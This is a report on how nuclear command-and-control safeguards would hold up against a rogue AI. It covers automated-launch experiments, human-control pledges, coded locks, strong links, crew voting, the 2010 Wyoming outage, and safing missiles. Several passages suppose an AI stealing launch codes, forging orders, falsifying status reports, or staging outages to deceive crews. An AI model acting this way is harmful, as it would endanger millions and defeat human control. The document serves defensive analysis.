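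The wording may have contributed to this result, because participants read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. A real system might have an override, so Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence when they repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

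The third experiment, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 members of the British Parliament. Each read the vague threat and then both explicit ones, in random order.

| MPs' average response | Vague threat | Explicit, Putin decides | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
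| Estimated risk of an accidental launch | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Yet they did not find the automated threat significantly more believable, or an accident significantly more likely. This fits poorly with the theory that automation makes people back down because they believe the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

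Only the first experiment, which used the strongest wording, found that automation made a threat both more believable and more effective. With the milder wording, automation made the threat only more believable among the public and only more effective among MPs. There is some, but inconsistent, evidence that automation helps a country make threats, and Schwartz and Horowitz themselves call the changes "meaningful but modest". Many respondents did not change their views.

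A real government would also have trouble proving that its system existed. The participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real state would be very unlikely to share its source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it, and the state could be bluffing. Its claim would also be harder to believe because leaders dislike giving up control. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a reasonable chance the system is real may be enough to make an opponent consider backing down, particularly if the country making the threat is losing a war or has a leader who distrusts the military.

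Bluffing would also complicate any attempt to stop an AI. If Russia falsely claimed to have an automatic launch system, other governments might be afraid to interfere with its communications.

The threats also have drawbacks for the country making them. Explicit threats of both kinds increased public support for military spending and reduced public support for nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose automating launches because of the risks of malfunction, hacking and excessive trust in computers. They recommend that nuclear-armed states make sure their forces can survive a first strike, which would give them less reason to build a system like Perimeter.

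### Promises to keep humans in control

All five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT have promised some form of human control over nuclear weapons, as have India and Pakistan, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The promises cover different things, and most have no means of enforcement.

| Commitment | What humans must control | Position in late 2026 |
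|---|---|---|
| US, British and French working paper, August 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | France cited it again in 2026, and the US made a similar promise in May 2026 |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply such promises |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | Carrying out the president's decisions | In force as a statement of policy |
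| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | NC3 systems, including those that use AI | Not legally binding |
| US Senate committee's draft defence bill, June 2026 | Any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Not law |

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Chris McGuire recalls suggesting the American promise at the White House in mid-2021. Defense Department staff found it odd and asked why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions. McGuire thinks the promise got into the 2022 nuclear policy review partly because officials had bigger matters to argue about.

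American officials then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council, says in the same discussion that the result was much simpler than the US policy. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. Vaddi would not call that an agreement, but it does show that they stated the same intention. Checking whether either country keeps its word would require knowing how its military uses AI, which both keep secret.

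Neither government has withdrawn the statement. In a November 2025 white paper, China called for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for weapons to stay under human control. In May 2026, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" when informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

The nuclear powers have been less willing to accept demands from other countries. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight of NC3 and urged nuclear powers to publish policies ensuring that AI would not start decisions on nuclear use by itself. It received 118 votes in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted no. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026),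 every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

The resolution demands human control and oversight of the whole of NC3, which is much broader than the US–China statement about the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could oppose it without supporting automated launches. The votes against it suggest that these governments want to define human control for themselves. A broader resolution on military AI passed much more easily in committee, by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The General Assembly put nuclear command and AI on its agenda again for the 2026 session.

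US law could soon become stricter. The existing section 1638 says that AI "should not compromise" the principle that people must act to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft does not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

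The draft would also require autonomous weapons to have a way for operators to intervene or stop them, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that they worked as intended, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

According to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill by October, while the Senate text was still the committee version. Congress had not enacted a final version by early December.

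### Would a human in the loop stop an AI?

The Defense Department's 2012 definition requires a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can instead act by itself, and a person can only intervene to stop it. Disabling a missile after an AI has decided to fire it is this weaker kind of control, because the launch goes ahead if nobody reacts in time.

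A strict human-in-the-loop rule would prevent governments from delegating the launch decision to an AI, as long as they obeyed it. Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding treaty against automated launches, but concede that verifying compliance might be impossible. The rule also becomes less clear once a war has started. In the ChinaTalk discussion, McGuire insists that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects governments to delegate later ones, perhaps even to AI. Vaddi imagines a president approving a plan once and autonomous systems then striking many targets without separate approval for each, though no US nuclear weapon works this way now.

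The rule helps against an intrusion because an AI cannot turn launch keys and would have to get people to turn them. But the rule adds little protection against a false order with valid codes.

The human-control rule protects least against deception, because a president who orders a strike on a false warning has still made the required decision. Promises that also cover "informing" the president are better than those that cover only the decision, because they at least put a person between the AI's output and the president, but that person would need independent evidence and enough time to use it. McGuire supports the human-control policy but also wants AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), because he expects it to improve early warning. Officials may therefore come to depend on the same systems they are supposed to check.

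The Soviet Union had a similar problem with a much simpler program. In the years before 1983, its officials used a computer model called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. They fed it mostly information that fitted their belief that the United States was aggressive, and its results reflected that belief. Although humans were in the loop throughout, this bias contributed, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, to the Soviet decision to raise the readiness of nuclear forces during a NATO exercise, Able Archer, in 1983.

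## Locks and interlocks on nuclear weapons

Even if a crew accepts a false order, several devices in the missile system and the warhead can still prevent a nuclear explosion. American designers follow a rule that *Nuclear Command and Control* gives as "authorization, environment, intent". The president or a lawful successor must have authorised the weapon's use. The weapon must have sensed the physical conditions of its delivery, such as a missile's acceleration. The officer in command of the aircraft, ship or other unit must have unambiguously ordered its use.

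Coded locks enforce the first condition and are designed to resist people. The devices that check the other two mainly guard against accidents. A switch that withstands lightning and fire may be useless against an intruder who knows which signal operates it, so these devices give less security against a rogue AI than their failure rates suggest.

### Permissive action links

American inspectors who visited Germany and Turkey around 1960 found nuclear-armed aircraft ready for take-off with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of US control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. President Kennedy then ordered technical controls on the roughly 7,000 American weapons held with NATO commands. Officials told Congress that the locks would protect the weapons from foreigners, but according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the officials worried even more about American officers acting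 alone.

A permissive action link (PAL) keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Entering the code lets the crew begin arming the weapon but does not set it off. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists five categories of PAL, which replaced simple combination locks.

| Category | Code | Locks after too many wrong entries |
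|---|---|---|
| A | Four digits | Not listed |
| B | Four digits | Later versions |
| C | Six digits | Yes |
| D | Six digits, several codes | Yes |
| F | Twelve digits, several codes | Yes |

With several codes in each lock, a president can release one batch of weapons and leave the rest locked. The limit on tries matters because computers guess quickly. A machine that entered one code per second would try all 10,000 four-digit codes in under three hours. With a hypothetical limit of five tries, it would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing a four-digit code and a 1 in 200 billion chance of guessing a 12-digit one. But anyone who can reach the keypad can disable the weapon by entering wrong codes on purpose.

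A thief could also try to bypass the lock. Designers therefore put it deep inside the weapon, and some weapons have an active protection system, which detects tampering and automatically damages critical parts. Stein and Feaver wrote in 1987 that even someone with a stolen weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory was believed unable to detonate it without the code. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) makes a weaker claim, describing PALs as a way to "delay" unauthorised acts. Delay is very useful against a thief because it gives guards time to arrive. An AI with no means of taking a warhead apart would be more likely to try to obtain the codes.

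Some weapons also have a command disablement system, which lets custodians make the warhead inoperable without an explosion. It is the closest thing to an off switch that US nuclear weapons are publicly known to have. According to the Department of Defense, a person has to activate it by hand. This makes it hard for an AI to misuse from a distance, but it also means nobody could use it to disable a whole missile field in a few minutes.

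The 1996 manual treats PALs as part of the warhead. Minuteman ICBMs have a related lock outside the warhead, the Positive Enable System, which requires a code before the missile can launch. Bombers have their own version, the Code Enable System. In each case the code comes from outside the crew.

### Keeping the codes secret

A code protects a weapon only if few people know it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command disliked the new locks, so it kept the missiles' authorisation code at eight zeros until 1977 and misled presidents and defence secretaries about this. Others say that the zeros were only one of the codes involved. Even if so, the military had left a lock at a setting that anyone might guess.

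A technician who unlocks one bomb for routine maintenance, such as changing its battery, must not learn a code that opens the others. American systems prevent this with public-key cryptography. The master code yields the code for each weapon, but nobody can work backwards from one weapon's code to the master.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear policy researcher Austin Long suggests using AI agents to keep cryptographic keys and software up to date, and rates the added risk as modest or negligible. That seems reasonable if the AI only tracks which sites are due for an update, but an AI that handled the keys would be much closer to what a rogue AI would most need to steal.

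### Strong links and weak links

US nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, according to *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998). None caused even a partial nuclear explosion, but some closely resembled a real attack. In 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it, one under its parachute. A bomb falling that way has no obvious way to detect whether its crew dropped it on purpose.

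Early designers assumed that a fire would melt the soldered joints and break the circuits, leaving the weapon inoperable. Plummer and Greenwood, both engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, call this a fatal flaw because some of the assumptions had no technical basis. A short circuit might disable a weapon or cause further damage with unpredictable results. Designers then switched to parts that would fail in a predictable way.

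In the newer design, a barrier surrounds the parts needed for a nuclear explosion and keeps out electrical energy. The energy can get through only at strong links, rugged mechanical switches that block it until they receive a particular signal. Any barrier will fail in a hot enough fire, so the designers added weak links, which are parts that the weapon needs to detonate and that fail early. A common example is a capacitor, which stores the energy for firing the detonators and contains materials with a low melting point. In a jet fuel fire, the capacitor should melt while the strong links are still working, leaving the weapon unable to detonate.

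A weapon generally has two strong links, one that responds to human intent and one that responds to flight. Designers prefer different mechanisms for the two to avoid a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several supposedly separate devices.

In 1998 the oldest weapons in the US stockpile still lacked the newer strong links, partly because there was little room for them.

### The arming signal

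The intent strong link opens only for a "unique signal", a sequence of events that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Each event is of type A or type B. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares this to a maze with two choices at each step and no way back. Metal teeth inside the strong link usually represent the correct order. A correct event moves the mechanism forward one step, and a wrong one locks it in a safe position.

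The sequence often has 24 events, which gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible patterns. A source that produced A and B at random would have about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of opening the switch before it locked.

But accidents are not random, and a damaged cable might send the same pulse over and over or alternate between two. Spray and Cooper therefore choose patterns that such repetitive sources are even less likely to produce than a random source. This lets engineers leave most of the wiring between the operator and the warhead out of the safety analysis, since damaged wiring would have to produce the whole pattern by chance.

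That benefit disappears if equipment along the way stores the pattern, because a single fault could then release all of it. The Department of Defense therefore requires that a human enter the intent signal and that the weapon not store it. If engineers automated this step by storing the pattern in a computer, they would undo much of the protection, whether or not the computer ran an AI.

The pattern is usually fixed and unclassified. It doesn't need to be secret to protect against fire and lightning, but it was not designed to stop an intruder who had looked it up.

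### Flight sensors

The other strong link depends on the weapon's path. A missile warhead goes through strong acceleration, then weightlessness, then the deceleration of re-entry. It stays safe unless accelerometers and similar sensors detect these conditions in the expected order. Artillery shells had to undergo acceleration thousands of times that of gravity before they could arm. Atomic demolition munitions, which soldiers carried to the target and set off with a timer, went through no distinctive conditions that sensors could detect, so the army relied on special containers.

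Flight sensors would stop an AI that somehow sent arming signals to a warhead in its silo. They would not help after a proper launch, because they would register a normal flight.

### The two-person rule

The US Department of Defense requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon. Both must be screened for reliability and familiar with the task, so that each can spot a mistake or an unauthorised act by the other. The screening includes an interview and checks of medical history and personal records, and supervisors keep reviewing people after they start the job.

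Shared control has prevented the use of a nuclear weapon at least once. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. Its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Three senior officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

Relying on several people to check has also failed badly. If five people each have a one in ten chance of missing an error, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 times. In 2007, workers at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six missiles carrying live nuclear warheads onto a bomber. Handlers, ground crew, a driver, a control centre and the plane's navigator each had a chance to notice. Some skipped their check and others did it carelessly, and the warheads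 were missing for 36 hours. *Nuclear Command and Control* concludes that people slack off when they expect someone else to check.

Launch crews have had lapses too. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*, Minuteman officers at two bases left the blast door of their launch centre open while one of them slept. One officer may nap on duty, but only with the door closed. Neither incident brought a launch closer, but they suggest that analysts should not treat two officers as two fully independent safeguards.

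### Votes and blocks between launch centres

For Minuteman missiles, the two-vote rule extends shared control from two people to two crews. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, quotes an officer who compares enabling a missile to cocking a pistol. The code enables the missile, and the key turns then launch it. To cast its vote, a crew must turn a key and three launch switches together. According to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, the second vote at the historical Delta One site could also come from an airborne command centre.

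Suppose each of a squadron's five crews has a 1% chance of wrongly voting to launch, independently of the others. The chance that at least two do so is about 0.1%, a tenth of the chance that a single crew does. But if one convincing message reaches all five crews, their decisions are no longer independent, and requiring a second vote may add very little protection.

Wiese explains that if one launch centre tries to inhibit an authorised launch, several others together can override it. This follows from the always/never requirement, so a single rebellious crew can neither start nor stop a nuclear strike.

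Borja (2019), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*, adds that a second centre monitors the commands each centre sends to its missiles. The ground centres also continuously block launch commands from aircraft, which serve as a backup if an attack destroys the underground crews. This blocking stopped on October 23, 2010, when a loose circuit card in one launch centre's computer jammed the shared line at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, and all five crews lost contact with their 50 missiles for just under an hour. Security cameras showed that the missiles were still in their silos. The crews could not have blocked a false launch command during that time, although it would still have needed to copy the genuine one.

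According to TWZ's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*, a Minuteman missile site that gets no response from its crew switches to a mode that leaves the crew out of the launch sequence and waits for a valid code from outside. Losing contact with the crew therefore does not cause a launch, so the system is not fail-deadly. But it is not fully fail-safe either, because a valid code can still launch the missile without the crew.

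### Two cases of an AI intrusion

How well these barriers would work against an AI depends mostly on whether it has the launch codes. An AI might control only the computers in one launch centre, or it might control the communications network for a whole squadron and also have valid launch codes.

| Barrier | AI in one launch centre | AI in the network with valid codes |
|---|---|---|
| Codes from outside the centre | Holds | Gone |
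| Two officers turning keys | Holds, unless the AI can imitate the key turns electronically | Holds only if the officers doubt the order |
| Vote from a second crew | Holds | Weak, because every crew sees the same order |
| Blocking by other centres | Holds | Unreliable, because the AI controls the links |
| Strong links | Hold | Probably open as part of a normal launch |
| Flight sensors | Hold while the missile is in its silo | Register a normal flight |

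In the first case, where the AI takes over one crew's equipment, it is well contained. The crew does not hold all the codes for its own missiles, so the AI could not get them all from that equipment. It could fake only one vote, and other crews would have a chance to notice and block it. The AI could interfere with a genuine launch order, but other centres could override the interference.

In the second case, almost everything depends on the crews, who can check the codes but not the reasons for the order. An officer might still refuse because the order arrived on a quiet day with no sign of a crisis. But even if that officer's crew had correctly recognised a fake, several other crews who believed the order could override an attempt to block it, under a rule meant to stop one disobedient crew from preventing a launch.

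The US normally aims its missiles at the open ocean, but this is a weak barrier to an attack. Borja cites a description of the policy as "little more than public relations", since crews can switch to wartime targets about as easily as changing a television channel. A valid launch order would also include the targets.

Shutting down the launch centres would be a risky response to either intrusion. The missiles could then receive commands from an aircraft, and the ground crews could no longer block them. The AI would still lack the codes in the first case, but in the second the shutdown could remove the last people able to refuse to launch. Closing a manual safety switch in each silo would be safer, if workers could get there in time.

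### Weapons without coded locks

British submarine missiles need no unlock code from London, because the officers keep the arming material in safes on board. The British government chose to trust these officers rather than risk having missiles that no survivor could unlock. A submarine at sea is also hard to steal from, and no foreign troops share custody of its weapons, so the dangers that led Kennedy to order locks hardly arise.

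The US Navy long resisted coded locks for similar reasons, and because messages to submarines can be slow and unreliable. It added them to its missile submarines only around the late 1990s. American crews now need an authorisation code from outside the boat to launch their missiles.

The British arrangement has no code for a hacker to steal, and an AI would have to persuade several officers to open the safes and fire. But if it did persuade them, with a forged message or false news that Britain had been destroyed, nobody ashore could stop the launch by withholding a code.

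A mathematical technique called secret sharing reduces the risk of losing the unlock code if the leadership is killed, without putting the code on every boat. In a simple version, the code is a number C. A trusted official picks a random slope *a* and draws the line *y* = C + *ax*. The official gives each of several ministers a different point on the line, but not the point where *x* is zero. Any two ministers can use their points to draw the line and find C. One minister alone learns nothing about C, because for every possible C there is a line through that minister's point.

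More elaborate versions can accept any of several combinations, such as two ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes American interest in backup arrangements that would let combinations of officials or commanders jointly release weapons in a crisis. An AI that broke into one holder's computer would gain nothing unless it also reached a second. But the holders would need to communicate after an attack, which a lone submarine may be unable to do.

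### Fail-safe reviews

Because no single device covers every danger, governments sometimes order a fail-safe review, an independent study of how well a country protects its nuclear weapons and related systems against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, led one for the Pentagon in the early 1990s. Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal year 2022, covering the weapons, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the warning systems.

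In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for new fail-safe reviews that take account of AI in every nuclear-armed country. The group, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, argues that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer be valid: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. It also wants governments to look beyond NC3 to AI in intelligence, targeting and cyber operations.

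The request makes sense, but a review helps only if repairs follow. The 2010 failure in Wyoming nearly repeated an earlier one. In 1998, investigators traced similar communications problems to a loose circuit card in the same type of computer and recommended changes, some of which the Air Force never made. It spent more than $10 million on fixes in 2011, after the second failure.

Reviews can also leave out whole systems. In 2010, President Obama ordered a study of the land-based missiles' exposure to cyberattack, and its conclusions remain secret. According to Borja, a Pentagon advisory board found three years later that nobody had carried out a full cyber inspection of the rest of the arsenal. It is reasonable to keep a list of weaknesses secret, but outsiders can then rarely tell whether anyone has fixed them.

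The belief that isolation and old equipment keep hackers out can survive a review if nobody tests it. Borja doubts it. One officer told Wiese that the missile complex is usually "off the grid" and that "nobody could hack in". Another spoke of "protection through antiquity", because modern computers can hardly connect to such old equipment. But in 2008 malicious software, probably from an infected USB stick, got into secret and top-secret military networks that had no direct connection to the internet. Old equipment can be infected too, and criminals were already spreading ransomware by floppy disk in 1989.

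Some faults also appear only when parts that work correctly on their own are combined. Borja's example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999 because its software misread turbulence as contact with the ground and switched off the engines. The software had followed its specification. Reviewers who checked the launch computers, the warning sensors and an AI planning tool separately could miss a similar error in how they interact.

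Military tests also tend to measure the "always" side of the requirement. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Strategic Command calculates the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and carry it out. A crew that obeyed a false order with valid codes would score perfectly on that measure. Reviewers who took the AI threat seriously would need to send crews convincing false orders in exercises and count how many they questioned.

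AI systems also change more often than nuclear hardware. A review of a strong link may stay valid for decades, while a software update could change how an AI tool behaves within a month. Some participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting in February 2026 said AI must never compromise existing fail-safes. The organisation itself suggests, among other things, barring support tools from taking on a riskier role in nuclear decisions without a new review, tests and permission.

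## Disabling missiles before launch

Every Minuteman silo has a switch that prevents its missile from launching. Maintenance workers use it to protect themselves while working beside a live rocket. Engineers call this safing, which means making a missile unable to launch until people reverse the step, usually by hand. Safing protects against an AI even if it has stolen the launch codes, because it cannot turn a key in a silo over a network. The drawback is that someone has to drive to each missile.

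### The safety switch

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015) describes how the switch works. A worker turns a key and pulls out a locking pin. This opens a circuit, so a launch command can no longer ignite the first-stage motor. The launch crew, several miles away, can still monitor the missile but cannot fire it. To re-enable the missile, two maintenance workers and two guards return to the silo and reset the switch, and the launch crew confirms that the missile passes a test.

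The group, an American non-profit that campaigns to take missiles off high alert, quotes a calculation by Bruce Blair of how long it would take to make the whole force ready again. Each team would spend an hour preparing and travelling. It would then need an hour and a half at each silo, most of it spent waiting for a heavy plug in the entrance to open, and about nine minutes to drive to the next. Blair assumed two teams for every ten missiles, so each team would visit five silos:

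1 + (5 × 1.5) + (4 × 0.15) = 9.1 hours

At that rate, 90 four-person teams (360 people) could restore all 450 missiles the United States had at the time in just over nine hours. Half as many teams would need a little over 17 hours. Strategic Command gave a longer estimate in 1994, of about four days to change the alert status of 580 missiles.

Blair's figures are for making missiles ready again, but disabling them involves the same journeys and the same wait at the entrance, so it should take about as long. An AI could try to get disabled missiles made ready again by sending false work orders, but it would have to deceive hundreds of workers, who identify themselves to the launch centre by telephone before they enter each silo. It might more easily falsify the status reports, so that commanders believed a missile was disabled when nobody had visited it.

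### The 1991 stand-down

The United States has safed a large missile force once. On September 27, 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that all 450 Minuteman II missiles would come off alert. According to the National Park Service, the deadline was 72 hours.

Strategic Air Command's official history (1991) describes how the command took its Minuteman II missiles off alert in two stages. On September 28, crews in the launch centres removed the control panels and codes they would have needed to send a launch order. That afternoon, General George Butler, who led the command, received word that all the Minuteman IIs and bombers were off alert. Maintenance crews then spent two days visiting the 450 silos and securing each missile with its safety switch.

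A government facing a rogue AI could follow the same order, starting with the launch centres because crews are already there. Removing the panels would stop an AI that was using the equipment there, but it might not stop one that imitated a command aircraft, since these aircraft can launch Minuteman missiles without the underground crews. Only the visits to the silos would stop an AI from launching by either route.

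Conditions in 1991 were very favourable. The president and the military agreed on what to do, communications worked, and nobody was trying to launch the missiles. The United States also kept 500 other ICBMs (450 Minuteman IIIs and 50 Peacekeepers) ready to fire throughout. And because the Minuteman IIs were due to be scrapped under an arms treaty, crews didn't have to return them to alert. The stand-down therefore confirms that crews can safe 450 missiles in about two days, but not that they can reverse the process in half a day.

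### Other ways to make a missile unable to fire

Brown and Lewis list several steps that go further than a switch. Technicians could store warheads elsewhere, or remove a missile's guidance unit or the warhead's bottle of tritium, a gas that increases the power of the explosion. On submarines, they could leave off the inverters, electronic devices that fit on the missile tubes. Brown and Lewis do not say how long any of this would take, but technicians already know how to swap guidance units because they regularly replace worn-out ones.

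A navy could also keep its submarines out of range of their targets. Modern submarine missiles can fly many thousands of kilometres, so a submarine might have to stay very far away. If it was 2,000 km out of range and travelled at 37 km/h, it would take a little over two days to get within range.

| Step | Who must act | Time to apply | Time to reverse | Could a network intruder undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
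| Remove panels and codes from launch centres | Launch crews | Hours, for 450 missiles in 1991 | Probably hours | Perhaps, by imitating a command aircraft |
| Open the safety switch | A team at each silo | Two days, for 450 missiles in 1991 | Half a day to four days for the whole force | No |
| Fit safety pins | A security team at each silo | More than 30 minutes for 50 missiles | Another visit to each silo | No |
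| Remove guidance units | Technicians at each silo | Longer than the switch | Refitting and testing each missile | No |
| Remove warheads | Specialists with guarded transport | Longer still | At least as long | No |
| Leave inverters off submarine missile tubes | Navy technicians | Best done before a patrol | Depends on whether the boat carries the parts | No |
| Keep submarines out of range | Submarine crews, on orders | Days, if already on patrol | Days | Only by deceiving the crew |

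The times in the last four rows are inferences from the kind of work involved. They suggest that the steps that are hardest to reverse are also the slowest to carry out. Removing warheads would be a sensible precaution for a government that had begun to distrust its own computers, but it would be too slow to stop an AI on the day it tried to launch. The submarine measures are also vulnerable if a boat is already at sea, because the order to withdraw has to reach it by radio, and an AI that controlled the transmitters could block the order or send a false one.

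On January 10, 1984, a guidance unit failed in a Minuteman III near the Nebraska–Wyoming border, and the crew's instruments showed some of the signals of a launch. The signals were out of sequence, and the crew was confident that the missile would not launch. The Air Force still took a cruder precaution and parked an armoured car on top of the silo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Armored Car Use to Block Missile Told* (1987). Explosive charges throw the silo door aside so fast during a launch that the car, with its brakes off, was supposed to drop onto the missile, though nobody had ever tested this. Technicians later confirmed that nothing was wrong beyond the failed unit.

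### The 2010 outage in Wyoming

In 1984, one missile sent false signals. During an outage at Warren Air Force Base in the early hours of October 23, 2010, a squadron of 50 missiles, a ninth of the country's land-based force, stopped sending usable signals.

VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong* reconstructs the night from Air Force emails, reports and transcripts of phone calls. About ten hours earlier, a maintenance worker had installed a new circuit card in the computer at one of the squadron's five launch centres. Either vibration shook the card loose or the worker had not pushed it in properly, leaving a gap of a sixteenth of an inch.

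The five centres share a communications line and take turns using it to check each missile's condition. With the card loose, one centre began to transmit out of turn. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the effect was like 50 people speaking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. The missiles' replies became unreadable, and the crews' screens showed every missile as down.

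A lieutenant on duty telephoned for support, said the crew had no idea what was happening, then broke off the call. At 3:17 a.m. another officer woke a colonel and began by saying that nothing had launched and nobody was dead. The crews took about 45 minutes to find and isolate the faulty centre. They then moved control of all 50 missiles to a single centre, and three of the others soon rejoined the network.

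Security forces had meanwhile checked the silos by camera. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that they took several hours to inspect all 50 sites in person.

Crews are used to losing contact with a single missile. John Noonan, a former launch officer at the same base, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it had happened "maybe three or four times" in 300 day-long shifts. Losing 50 at once was a common-cause failure. The five centres were meant to back one another up, but one card had disabled a line that they all depended on.

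A review board looked for the root cause of the outage, and the Air Force's investigation linked it to two failures in the summer of 1998. In 2011, the Air Force paid for repairs that included equipment to detect jamming on the shared line and hardware to hold the cards firmly in place.

President Obama also ordered a secret study of whether hackers could get at the missiles. The 88-page report, "Red Domino", was finished in December 2011, and people who know about it disagree over what it found. Blair wrote that it showed Minuteman missiles were vulnerable to a disabling cyberattack. Robert Morris, a retired Air Force colonel who co-wrote it, told VICE News that "everything came back clean".

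### Why a silent missile may still launch

The Wyoming outage is good evidence that someone trying to stop an AI could not make missiles harmless just by cutting the cables to their silos. The Air Force said at the time, to reassure people, that the missiles' wartime capability "was never affected". This means the missiles could still have launched on a radio command from an aircraft while their own crews could not see or control them. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), which drew on press reports, the silos' intrusion alarms had also stopped working, as had the alarms that warn if someone separates a warhead from its missile.

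A few weeks later, Blair described the worst case in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* He wrote that if a rogue crew had sent a launch command moments before the outage, or an intruder had sent one by radio during it, the missiles would have waited about 30 minutes to give other crews a chance to cancel. During the outage, the crews could not have detected or cancelled the command, so the missiles would have launched after the delay. The delay presumably applies to commands without the usual two votes, because a normal launch takes only about a minute.

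The Air Force's procedure for this situation is to send teams to every silo to insert safety pins, which physically prevent the missile from arming and launching. Blair wrote that the teams could not have finished within 30 minutes. His account of a silo visit suggests that they could not even have entered a silo in that time, because opening the entrance alone takes an hour.

Blair called the scenario remote, and the Air Force said there had never been any danger of an unauthorised launch. An attacker would still have needed valid codes. Blair thought an insider might supply them, and pointed to a lapse in 1993, when unauthorised people had access to the book of unlock codes on a command aircraft. The Air Force has a strong case that the loose card alone could not have caused a launch, since a jammed line cannot produce a coded order. Its case is weaker for an intruder who already had the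 codes, because the outage left the crews unable to block a false command.

The camera checks also could not have shown whether a missile had received a command and was waiting. A closed silo door shows only that the missile has not launched yet.

An AI could exploit this uncertainty by causing an outage that looked like a faulty card, so that crews spent the first half-hour looking for a hardware problem. It could also leave the line working and send the crews false reports that all was well. In both cases, people would have to go to the silo and look at the switch to be sure. One advantage of safing a missile over cutting a cable is that the missile keeps reporting to its crew, who can compare those reports with what the team at the silo found.

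### Safety against availability

In an assessment of the US silo force against the principles of dependable computing, Borja considers whether the Air Force could leave the switch open all the time. Two of those principles, availability and safety, conflict here. Availability means that a system serves authorised users promptly, and safety means that its operation, intended or not, does no harm.

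The missile force is well prepared to launch when ordered. A launch order can reach the crews by telephone, satellite or radio, and if one launch centre fails, another can take over its missiles. Technicians also run simulated launches on missiles in their silos, testing the electronics up to the point of ignition. But the Air Force uses physical safeguards against launch, such as pins and manual switches, only during maintenance.

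Borja points out that the Air Force could use those measures every day. A team would then have to visit each missile before it could launch, which would take "minutes to hours" depending on how many people were available. That estimate seems low for the whole force, given Blair's figure of nine hours and Strategic Command's figure of four days.

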